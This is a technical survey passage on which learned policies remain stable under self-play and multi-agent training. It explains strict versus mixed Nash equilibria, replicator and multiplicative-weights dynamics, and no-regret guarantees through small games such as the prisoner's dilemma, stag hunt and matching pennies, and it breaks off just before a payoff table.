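# Which Learned Policies Survive Self-Play and Multi-Agent Training

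## Games, learning rules and what counts as survival

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A common method is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, either its current version or earlier ones. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the settings where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

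Self-play is easiest to set up when the two sides have mirrored roles. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that one policy can play both colours in chess if the program swaps the two sides of the board before the policy's copy moves. The copy then counts as part of the environment, so any single-agent training method applies. However, this environment changes whenever the agent does. When agents learn together, each improvement by one changes the problem the others face, so they lack the fixed target that a single agent has in a fixed environment. A training run may settle, cycle or wander, and game theory provides most of the terms for distinguishing these outcomes.

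### Games and equilibria

A policy, or strategy in game theory, is a rule for choosing an agent's action, possibly at random, in every situation it could face. A game consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game between two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. A general-sum game doesn't have this restriction, so one outcome can be better than another for every agent.

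Three small games serve as test cases throughout. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first action | Only agent 1 takes it | Only agent 2 takes it | Both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
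| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can help the other by giving up some of its own reward. In the stag hunt, it takes two hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Matching pennies is the only zero-sum game of the three. Agent 1 wins if the two coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ.

A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other agents' given policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response whatever the other agent does, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. In the stag hunt, the best response depends on the partner. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when q exceeds 3/4. In matching pennies,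 one agent would gain by switching, whatever pair of actions they choose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, if agents can randomize. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each agent a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. The stag hunt has three: both agents hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability and receive an average payoff of zero.

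Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts the definition in training terms: if all agents but one are frozen, a further step of policy improvement gains the remaining agent nothing. That agent may still be able to change its policy. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, either agent could switch to playing heads every time and lose nothing, as long as the other agent's policy didn't change.

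A strict equilibrium removes that freedom. It is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent has exactly one best response, so any agent that deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Mutual defection is strict, since a lone cooperator drops from 1 to 0. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are also strict: an agent loses 1 by leaving the stag and 3 by leaving the hare. A mixed equilibrium can never be strict. If an agent randomizes between two actions at equilibrium, both must earn the same, because otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one. Any other mixture of the two then does equally well.

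### Situations on and off the path

The three games above each consist of a single simultaneous move. In longer games, a policy has to cover every situation, meaning every sequence of observations and own actions that could precede an agent's turn. A situation is on-path if it has a positive probability of arising when everyone follows the current policies, and off-path otherwise. According to Murphy, one limitation of equilibrium concepts is that they leave off-path behaviour unspecified. This can cause problems when the agents are still learning or the environment changes.

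*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) starts from three policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. If each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 per round. A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. When each round is weighted by its probability of being played, the defector averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 per round, so constant defection is a poor reply to tit-for-tat. An unconditional cooperator also earns 3 per round against tit-for-tat, because the two policies differ only in how they respond to defection and neither defects first.

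### Learning rules

In best-response dynamics, the simplest rule, agents take turns switching to a best response to the others' current policies. In the prisoner's dilemma they reach mutual defection once each agent has moved, but in matching pennies they cycle endlessly through the four pairs of actions.

In fictitious play, each agent counts how often the others have taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies and found that the agents kept switching actions, in longer and longer runs, while the overall frequency of heads was 0.5025 for both after 20,000 steps. The average policy was close to equilibrium, but the current policy at each step was a fixed action that a well-informed opponent would beat every time. Its exploitability, the amount a worst-case opponent can win against it, was therefore at the maximum. A claim that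 a learner "converges" may be about the average policy or the current policy, so readers need to check which.

The replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology. Let $x_i$ be the share of a large population that plays strategy $i$, $f_i$ the average payoff of that strategy against the population, and $\bar f$ the average payoff over everyone. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j .$$

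A strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. In the stag hunt, with $x$ for the share of stag hunters, the replicator equation becomes $dx/dt = x(1-x)(4x-3)$. The share rises when it is above 3/4 and falls when it is below. The same equation describes learning if we treat the shares as a single agent's action probabilities. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin about a simple rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it has just brought. As the rule's steps shrink towards zero, its path approaches the replicator path over any finite period.

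Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy, usually the weights of a neural network. The agent plays, compares the payoff from each action with the average payoff in that situation, and shifts the parameters to make an action more likely if the difference (the advantage) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Much of the theory concerns a related family, follow-the-regularized-leader, in which an agent favors the actions with the highest total payoff so far.

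A Q-learning agent estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for any action in the next situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one to explore. When several agents run Q-learning separately, each treats the others as part of the environment.

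### Four senses of survival

"This policy survives training" can mean four different things, and a policy may survive in one sense and fail in another.

In the weakest sense, a policy survives if a learning rule that starts exactly at that policy makes no change. Under the replicator equation, a population made up wholly of cooperators does not change in the prisoner's dilemma, because there are no defectors whose share could grow. But full cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. With a share $x$ of cooperators, the equation is $dx/dt = -x(1-x)(1+x)$, which is negative for every mixture, so any positive share of defectors takes over.

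A stronger requirement is that learning stays near the policy after a small push. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) define this requirement probabilistically for learners with noisy feedback. For any neighborhood of the equilibrium and any probability below 1, there must be a smaller neighborhood such that learning that starts in the smaller one stays in the larger one with at least that probability. They cannot require certainty because one unlucky run of payoffs may permanently drive a learner away from the equilibrium.

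Learning can stay near an equilibrium without returning to it after a push. Suppose two populations play matching pennies, one in each role, and let $x$ and $y$ be their shares of heads. Under the replicator equation the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes, so after a push the shares circle the equilibrium on a closed loop. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the share of stag hunters returns to 100 per cent after a push reduces it to 90. Giannou and colleagues call an equilibrium attracting if learning that starts close enough converges to it with high probability, and reserve "stochastically asymptotically stable" for equilibria that learning both stays near and converges to.

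Finally, separate training runs can arrive at the policy from different starting points. A policy that recovers from a small push may not be reached from every start. If a push reduces the share of stag hunters in a population to 70 per cent, the population ends up hunting hare, and if starting shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three runs in four end at hare. Giannou and colleagues note that in a game with several equilibria, no single equilibrium can attract learners from every start, and García and Traulsen make the same point about tit-for-tat and constant defection in the repeated dilemma.

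The following table applies the four tests to the replicator equation, with a single population for the two symmetric games.

| Policies | Learning stops there | Stays near after a small push | Returns | Runs arrive from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, all cooperate | yes | no | no | no other start |
| Prisoner's dilemma, all defect | yes | yes | yes | every mixed start |
| Stag hunt, all stag | yes | yes | yes | starts above 3/4 stag |
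| Stag hunt, all hare | yes | yes | yes | starts below 3/4 stag |
| Stag hunt, 3/4 stag | yes | no | no | no other start |
| Matching pennies, half heads | yes | yes | no | no other start |

These answers depend on the learning rule as well as the game. Matching pennies passes the second test only because the replicator equation moves in infinitely small steps. Garrido-Merchán let both agents follow their gradients in a continuous version of the game, with a step size of 0.1, and calculated that the distance from equilibrium grows by about half a per cent per step, from 1.41 to 3.83 after 200 steps. With a smaller step size, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

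Which policies are stationary also depends on the learning rule. For policy gradient in games with many states, *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) sets out three relations that hold for all but exceptional payoffs: every strict equilibrium is stable, every stable policy is first-order stationary, and the first-order stationary policies are exactly the Nash equilibria. Universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is at rest under the replicator equation but is not first-order stationary under policy gradient, because the gradient there points towards defection.

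### Costless deviations

A payoff-neutral deviation is a change of policy that leaves the deviating agent's payoff unchanged against the policies it currently meets. The agent either switches to an action with the same payoff in a situation that arises, or changes what it would do in a situation that never arises.

Garrido-Merchán gives a one-agent example in which all actions earn the same. An agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss it cannot see and scores 1 if it is right. If it guesses one side with probability $p$, its expected score is $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$ whatever $p$ is, so there is nothing to learn. An agent in matching pennies whose opponent plays heads half the time is in the same position. A policy can also change in a situation that never arises, as when a tit-for-tat player among cooperators stops retaliating.

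A short calculation covers both forms. Let $d(s)$ be the probability that play reaches situation $s$ under the current policies, and $Q(s,a)$ the agent's expected payoff if it takes action $a$ there and everyone then carries on as before. Since a situation includes its own history, it comes up at most once in a play. If the agent moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from action $a$ to action $b$ in that situation, its expected payoff changes by

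$$\varepsilon \cdot d(s) \cdot \bigl[\,Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The product is zero when the two actions earn the same, because the bracket is zero, and when the situation never arises, because $d(s)$ is zero. In the second case the bracket can take any value, so action $b$ could be disastrous without changing the expected payoff. The multi-agent policy gradient in Murphy's account contains the same two factors, since it averages over the histories that the current policies produce and weights each action by its advantage. Its slope is exactly zero along a deviation that leaves the expected payoff unchanged.

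Other learning rules have the same limit. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two strategies' shares obeys $\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_i/x_j) = f_i - f_j$, so strategies with equal payoffs keep their initial ratio. A population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, without defectors, can stay at any mixture of the two. In Q-learning, the estimates for two equally good actions approach the same number, so estimation error or the program's tie-breaking rule determines the choice between them. A table of estimates keeps its initial values for situations the agent never visits.

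Off-path situations also make strict equilibria rare in long games. Any sequential game can be rewritten as a one-move game in which each agent chooses a complete deterministic policy at the start. Two policies that differ only off the path are then different choices with the same payoff. If an equilibrium never reaches some situation where an agent has more than one available action, that agent has at least two best responses, so the equilibrium is not strict. This applies to two tit-for-tat players, and to chess, where a pair of deterministic policies follows a single line of play through an enormous tree.

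"Costless" means only that a policy loses nothing against its current opponents. In matching pennies, always playing heads loses nothing on average against an opponent who mixes evenly, but it loses 1 per round once the opponent notices and starts always playing the winning reply. In the repeated dilemma above, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 per round against a constant defector, while tit-for-tat would earn 0.9.

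Training can still move a policy along a deviation that does not lower its reward, because reward is not the only influence on the policy. Agents learn from samples, so an agent that happens to win several rounds with heads will make heads more likely, even if tails would have done as well on average. Random exploration occasionally brings agents into situations they would not otherwise reach, which makes $d(s)$ small instead of zero and lets reward have some effect there. Many methods also add an entropy bonus, a term that favours randomness. Garrido-Merchán analyses the continuous-time limit of a common form of Q-learning, where such a term pushes action probabilities towards equality. In the coin-guessing game, it would move $p$ to one half, although every other value of $p$ scores just as well.

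## Proofs that strict equilibria attract learners and others do not

When two actions earn the same reward, an agent gains nothing by keeping its current mixture of them. Whether the mixture lasts depends on the learning rule and on the noise in what the agent observes. Theorists have worked this out in most detail for the follow-the-regularized-leader family of learning rules. Their main result is that, under these rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract learners only if it is strict.

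### The update rule

Each agent keeps a score for each of its actions. After every round it adds an estimate of what each action would have earned, and it then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $Y_{i,n}$ be agent $i$'s list of scores in round $n$, $X_{i,n}$ its action probabilities, $\hat v_{i,n}$ its payoff estimates and $\gamma_n$ the step size. Giannou and colleagues write the rule as

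$$Y_{i,n+1} = Y_{i,n} + \gamma_n \hat v_{i,n}, \qquad X_{i,n} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl\{\langle Y_{i,n}, x\rangle - h_i(x)\bigr\}.$$

The term $\langle Y_{i,n}, x\rangle$ is the average score under the probabilities $x$. If the agent maximized that term alone, it would put all its probability on the action with the highest score, as in fictitious play. The regularizer $h_i$ is a penalty that is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so the agent shifts probability towards that action gradually.

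The best-known member of the family is multiplicative weights, which uses the penalty $\sum_a x(a)\log x(a)$. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, give its closed form for a constant step size $\eta$ and payoffs $u_t(a)$:

$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}}{\sum_b x_t(b)\,e^{\eta u_t(b)}} .$$

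Suppose both agents in the stag hunt choose stag with probability 0.8. Stag then earns 3.2 on average and hare earns 3, so with a step size of 0.1 each agent's probability of stag rises to 0.803. If both start at 0.7, stag earns 2.8 and the probability falls to 0.696. With two actions, the log-odds $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ are easier to follow than the probability $x$, because each round changes them by exactly the step size times the payoff difference.

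Agents may get their payoff estimates in two ways. Under full feedback, an agent learns after each round what every action would have earned against the others' actual moves, as a driver can look up travel times on other routes. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff it received. It can still estimate every action's payoff by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took and recording zero for all other actions. If an agent hunts stag one time in ten and its partner always does, it records 40 for stag in one round out of ten and 0 in the other nine, which averages to the correct payoff of 4. These estimates become very noisy when an action's probability is small, so each agent also plays at random with a small probability $\varepsilon_n$. This adds a slight bias, because each agent is now learning against partners who sometimes act at random.

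### The strictness theorem

Giannou and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable under these rules if and only if it is strict. This means that strict equilibria keep and attract nearby learners with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and no other equilibria do. The equivalence holds under both full and bandit feedback, even though the poorer information in bandit feedback slows a single learner's progress considerably.

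The theorem requires the step sizes $\gamma_n$ to add up to infinity, because otherwise learning could stall before reaching the equilibrium. Under bandit feedback, $\sum_n \gamma_n^2/\varepsilon_n$ must also be finite to limit the accumulated noise, and $\sum_n \gamma_n\varepsilon_n$ must be finite to limit the accumulated bias. If $\gamma_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ and $\varepsilon_n$ like $1/n^q$, exponents slightly above 2/3 for $p$ and 1/3 for $q$ can meet both conditions.

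Giannou and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium attracts learners, but their proof of instability covers only mixed equilibria. To conclude that only strict equilibria attract learners, they assume a generic game, one in which no equilibrium leaves an equally good action unused. Almost all payoff tables meet this condition if their entries are drawn independently, but the condition fails for two tit-for-tat players, because unconditional cooperation would earn them just as much.

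### From the replicator equation to regularized learning

The result has a long history in evolutionary game theory. In *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, Ritzberger and Weibull (1993) treated it as known that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under a broad class of continuous-time selection processes. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund call the close connection between such processes and Nash equilibrium the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory".

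The argument for the replicator equation goes back to a conservation law that Ethan Akin discovered. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, extended it to all of follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time with exact payoffs. As learning moves a set of possible starting scores, the set may stretch and bend, but its volume never changes, whatever the game.

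An agent's payoff from an action depends on what the others do and not on its own probabilities, so each score grows at a rate that doesn't depend on that score. The volume of the cloud grows or shrinks according to the sum, over all scores, of how much each score's growth rate depends on the score itself. Every term in that sum is zero, so the volume stays constant.

A fully mixed equilibrium corresponds to a definite set of score differences. If it attracted every nearby start, learning would shrink a cloud of starting points with positive volume to a single point, which the conservation law forbids. This argument doesn't apply to pure equilibria. Under multiplicative weights, an action reaches probability 1 only when its lead in score is infinite, so the cloud can move towards infinity at constant volume while the corresponding probabilities converge to 1. For an equilibrium in which only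 some agents randomize, or agents randomize over only some actions, Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to the actions in use. The equilibrium is fully mixed in that smaller game, so the same argument shows that it cannot attract every nearby start.

This proof fails for learners that take discrete steps on noisy data, because random jumps do not preserve volume. Giannou and colleagues therefore needed different arguments to prove both directions.

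### Why a payoff gap outruns noise

Consider an agent with two actions near a strict equilibrium, and let $L_n$ be the log-odds of its equilibrium action. Under multiplicative weights,

$$L_{n+1} = L_n + \gamma_n\,(g_n + \text{noise}_n),$$

where $g_n$ is the payoff gap between the equilibrium action and the other one. As long as the other agents stay near the equilibrium, $g_n$ is larger than some positive number $g$. The gap's total contribution is then at least $g\sum_n\gamma_n$, which grows without limit. The noise averages to zero, and if its variance is at most $\sigma^2$, the variance of its total contribution is at most $\sigma^2\sum_n\gamma_n^2$, which is finite. The gap wins eventually, and the probability of the equilibrium action tends to 1.

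The risk is that a run of bad luck in the early rounds could push the agents so far from the equilibrium that the gap changes sign, after which the same mechanism would move them further away. To bound this risk, Giannou and colleagues use a measure of distance from equilibrium suited to the regularizer. For multiplicative weights at a pure equilibrium, the distance is the sum, over all agents, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent plays its equilibrium action.

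Suppose the payoff gaps favour the equilibrium everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and the agents start closer than $\varepsilon/4$. The payoff gaps can only reduce the agents' distance from the equilibrium, but random noise, bias, and overshoot from finite steps can increase it. A standard inequality for running sums of random errors shows that, if the steps are small enough, then with high probability each of these errors adds less than $\varepsilon/4$ over the whole infinite run. The total distance therefore stays below $\varepsilon$, so the agents never leave the region where the payoff gaps favour the equilibrium.

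### Why ties cannot hold a learner

At the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, stag and hare both earn 3 on average. With full feedback, an agent sees stag earn 1 more than hare when its partner hunts stag, and 3 less when its partner hunts hare. The partner hunts stag three times in four, so the average difference is zero. But with a step size of 0.1, a single round moves the agent's probability of stag from 0.75 to either 0.768 or 0.690.

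The agent cannot stay in a neighbourhood narrower than those jumps for even one round. Giannou and colleagues use this to prove by contradiction that mixed equilibria are not stable. If one were stable, learning that started close enough would stay within any chosen distance of it with any chosen probability below 1. They choose a distance shorter than an ordinary jump and a probability higher than the chance of avoiding such a jump, so the condition fails. The proof holds for every choice of step sizes.

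The same surprise has little effect at a strict equilibrium. If an agent hunts stag with probability 0.999 and then sees its partner go for a hare, that probability drops only to 0.9987, because a small change in scores hardly affects the probability of an action whose score is far above the others.

This half of the theorem is weaker than the claim that "mixed equilibria repel learners". It shows that noise pushes agents out of a small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but not how far they go or whether they come back. If the step size shrinks over time, later pushes are also smaller. The agents' behaviour after a push depends on the payoffs near the equilibrium.

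### The stag hunt with two learners

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which two separate agents hunt stag. Without noise and with very small steps, multiplicative weights follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4y-3), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(4x-3).$$

Near the point where both players always hunt stag, both brackets are close to 1, so both probabilities rise. Near the point where both always hunt hare, the brackets are close to −3, so both probabilities fall. These points are the two strict equilibria, and learners that start near either one move toward it.

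Let $x = 3/4 + a$ and $y = 3/4 + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are small deviations from the mixed equilibrium. To a first approximation, $da/dt = \tfrac34 b$ and $db/dt = \tfrac34 a$. Equal deviations grow like $e^{0.75t}$, or tenfold in about 31 rounds with a step size of 0.1, while exactly opposite deviations shrink at the same rate. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle. Noise constantly keeps the deviations from being exactly opposite, and any imbalance grows, so the agents end up at all stag or all hare, depending largely on where they started.

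In matching pennies the corresponding equations are $da/dt = b$ and $db/dt = -a$, and their solutions circle the equilibrium. An agent's deviation does not appear in its own equation in either game, for the same reason that the cloud of scores keeps its volume. Since no agent corrects its own error directly, growth in one direction has to balance any shrinkage in another. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) cites a series of papers that rule out attraction to mixed equilibria for this reason.

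The stag hunt's mixed equilibrium is unstable under a much wider range of rules. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) uses the index, a number that is +1 or −1 for each equilibrium of a generic symmetric game. Demichelis and Ritzberger had already proved that an equilibrium with index −1 is not asymptotically stable under any "myopic" adjustment process, one that responds only to current payoffs. Pure equilibria have index +1, and the indices of all equilibria add up to +1. The stag hunt has two pure equilibria, so its mixed equilibrium has index −1 and is not asymptotically stable under any myopic process. The note also proves the converse, that every equilibrium with index +1 is asymptotically stable under some myopic process.

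### Equilibria with a costless deviation

If some agent can change its policy without lowering its payoff, the equilibrium is not strict, so it cannot be a stable attractor by itself. This applies to every mixed equilibrium, and also to pure ones in which an unused policy earns the same payoff as the one in use, as when two players both use tit-for-tat.

A set of policies can attract learners even if no single point in it does so by itself. For example, two tit-for-tat players might drift among policies that cooperate with each other without changing their behaviour, at least until the drift removes the threat that kept defection unprofitable. Flokas and colleagues proved that under multiplicative weights and similar rules, every asymptotically stable set contains at least one combination of pure actions.

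### Noise that never fades

The 2021 theorem does not settle the case of pure equilibria in which an unused action earns the same payoff as the one played. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) settles it in a continuous-time model where random shocks continually hit the scores, and neither the shocks nor the learning rate shrinks over time. Under mild conditions on the regularizer, an equilibrium in this model is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. The proof does not require the game to be generic.

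Learning can stay near a strict equilibrium even under permanent noise, because the payoff gap raises the lead in score in proportion to elapsed time $t$, while the accumulated noise grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$. At a tie there is no gap, so only noise changes the difference in scores. Cauvin and colleagues proved that, in any game and at any noise level, each agent comes arbitrarily close to some pure action in finite time. The agent may later move away. Learning can settle permanently only at a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never settles in a game without one, such as matching pennies.

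An entry game, in which an incumbent firm can threaten a newcomer, illustrates the effect of noise. Without noise, about half the starting points led to policies that were still partly random, but no run can end at such a policy when there is any amount of noise.

These conclusions depend on where the noise enters. Shocks to the scores add a term to the log-odds that averages to zero, so the payoff gap determines which way the log-odds drift. In an older model by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, members of a population imitate one another, and the shocks act on the population shares. In log-odds, these shocks also produce a steady drift towards whichever action already has a share near 1. If the difference between the two actions' shocks has variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, this drift approaches $\sigma^2/2$ as the share approaches 1. A defector gains 2 by leaving mutual cooperation in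 the prisoner's dilemma, so a variance above 4 would be enough to make mutual cooperation stable. Cauvin and colleagues note that under the imitation model every pure action combination becomes stable once the noise is strong enough. Before applying the strictness theorem to a real training process, we therefore need to know that its randomness comes mainly from noisy payoff estimates.

### How far the proofs reach

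The theorems apply to games with finitely many actions and a single simultaneous move. Sequential games fit this form only if each complete policy counts as one action, and no practical learner keeps a separate score for every complete policy. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* comes closer to reinforcement learning, because its agents move through many states and estimate gradients from whole episodes. It proves that strict equilibrium policies attract nearby learners with high probability, and that a small change to the update lets them reach the equilibrium in finitely many episodes. The proof assumes that every policy has a positive probability of visiting every state, which excludes off-path situations, where deviations that don't lower an agent's payoff are most common. The policies are also tables with a separate entry for each action in each state.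 In a neural network, an update for one situation changes behaviour in others, and none of these proofs covers that.

The 2021 theorem also requires step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate, while practitioners often keep them constant or stop training early. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which two agents with constant step sizes and noisy feedback played a zero-sum game with a continuous range of actions and a unique equilibrium. Their final choices were spread around the equilibrium, more tightly with smaller steps and weaker noise. Constant steps keep the agents moving when the equilibrium lies in the interior of the policy space, as it does in this game.

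The instability of mixed equilibria also depends on the learning rule. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, studied a version of multiplicative weights in which each agent extrapolates from its opponent's last change, responding to $2y_t - y_{t-1}$ instead of $y_t$. They proved that, without noise, two such agents converge to a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game from any fully mixed start if the game has finitely many rest points and the product of the two step sizes is at most 1/6 (for payoffs between −1 and 1). For example, two such agents with step sizes of 0.4 converge to the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. If they extrapolate at half this strength or less, the mixed equilibrium becomes unstable again.

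So and Ma obtained a similar result for agents that move a small fraction of the way towards a softened best response in each round. Near some mixed equilibria, these agents converge to a close approximation of the equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. Near others, including the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, some rules of this type cannot get beyond a certain accuracy at any learning rate.

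The theorems assume that each agent learns on its own, so self-play with a single shared policy needs separate treatment. Suppose a game gives both agents a payoff of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Two separate learners leave the equilibrium in which each chooses both actions with equal probability, and they settle on different actions. A single policy that plays both sides can't do this. Its probability $x$ of choosing the first action follows $dx/dt = x(1-x)(1-2x)$, which converges to $1/2$ from every mixed starting point. Noise would still move the policy, but the payoffs push it back. Deviations that leave an agent's payoff unchanged can therefore destabilize a mixed equilibrium between separate learners but be harmless to the same equilibrium in self-play.

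Even where the theorem applies, attraction is local and may be slow. In a potential game, such as the stag hunt, a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Anagnostides and colleagues constructed two-agent potential games with $m$ actions per agent in which follow-the-regularized-leader needs at least on the order of $2^{c\,m\log m}$ rounds, for some constant $c > 0$, to get close to any equilibrium. Smaller steps do not necessarily avoid this. One source of delay is that scores accumulate over the whole history. If one action outperforms another by 1 in each of a thousand rounds, an agent with a constant step size needs about a thousand rounds of the opposite before it favours the other action.

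Finally, a strict equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is strict, so by the theorem it attracts nearby learners. Multiplicative-weights agents converged to defection in the simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026). By contrast, So and Ma found that if a mixed equilibrium is stable in their sense, no small joint change of policy would benefit every agent, ignoring the part of each agent's payoff that its own choices cannot affect. The stag hunt's mixed equilibrium fails this test because both agents gain by hunting stag more often together. The equilibrium where both hunt hare is strict, but it gives each agent a payoff 1 lower than when both hunt stag.

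## Proofs about games without a strict equilibrium

Many games, such as matching pennies, have no strict equilibrium, so follow-the-regularized-leader agents have no stable equilibrium to converge to. This leaves open what the agents do instead and whether another learning rule would reach the equilibrium.

### Circling in matching pennies

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 play heads. Heads earns agent 1 $4y-2$ more than tails on average, and earns agent 2 $2-4x$ more. The replicator equation is therefore

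$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(2-4x).$$

The logarithm of $x(1-x)$ changes at the rate $-2(1-2x)(1-2y)$, and the logarithm of $y(1-y)$ at the rate $+2(1-2x)(1-2y)$. These rates cancel, so the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant and play stays on a closed loop. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and smaller values correspond to wider loops.

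Suppose play starts at $x=0.9$ and $y=0.5$, where the product is 0.0225. Agent 1 plays heads too often, so agent 2 shifts towards tails. Agent 1 then does better with tails and shifts that way too, which leads agent 2 to return to heads. Both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. At either extreme, an agent could lose 0.8 per round on average to an opponent that knew its probabilities.

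Over each loop, however, $x$ and $y$ both average one half. The log-odds of $x$ change at the rate $4y-2$ and return to their starting value after each loop, so $4y-2$ must average zero, which gives the result for $y$. The same argument with the log-odds of $y$ gives the result for $x$.

*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives an identity that explains the constant. An agent's distance from any fixed policy grows at a rate equal to its current policy's payoff minus the fixed policy's payoff. In matching pennies the equilibrium policy, an even mixture, always earns zero on average, so an agent moves away from equilibrium while it is winning and towards it while it is losing. One agent wins what the other loses, so their total distance from equilibrium never changes.

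With discrete steps, the agents don't stay on the loop. If both use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and see exact average payoffs, the first round moves $y$ from 0.5 to 0.46 and reduces the product from 0.0225 to 0.02236. Each step is a straight line in log-odds, while the loop curves inwards, so the step ends slightly outside the loop. The product falls every round and tends to zero, so the agents spiral out towards pure actions. If the step sizes shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, the total outward drift is finite, and the agents end up circling on a wider loop.

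Even with a constant step size of 0.1, each agent's long-run average probability of heads stays within 0.05 of one half. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that play can have good averages like these and still be divergent, periodic or chaotic. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, describe play in zero-sum games more generally as typically periodic under the replicator dynamic and often chaotic under multiplicative weights, although some forms of added regularization can end the cycling.

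### What no-regret learning guarantees

An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have received from the best fixed action:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u_i(a, a_{-i,t}) - u_i(a_t)\bigr].$$

Here $a_t$ is the joint action in round $t$, and $a_{-i,t}$ is the other agents' part of it. A learning rule is no-regret if $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$ is at most zero in the limit as $T$ grows. In continuous time, follow-the-regularized-leader has a much stronger guarantee: its total regret never exceeds the difference between the regularizer's maximum and minimum values. For the replicator equation with two actions, this difference is $\ln 2$, so total regret over the whole run is at most about 0.69.

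When every agent is no-regret, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action chosen in advance. The convergence follows directly because an agent's regret divided by $T$ is exactly what it would gain by switching to the best fixed action against the recorded frequencies. In a two-agent zero-sum game, each agent's average policy therefore approaches an equilibrium policy.

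In other games the guarantee can be very weak. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) illustrates this with a symmetric game adapted from Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk. The table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

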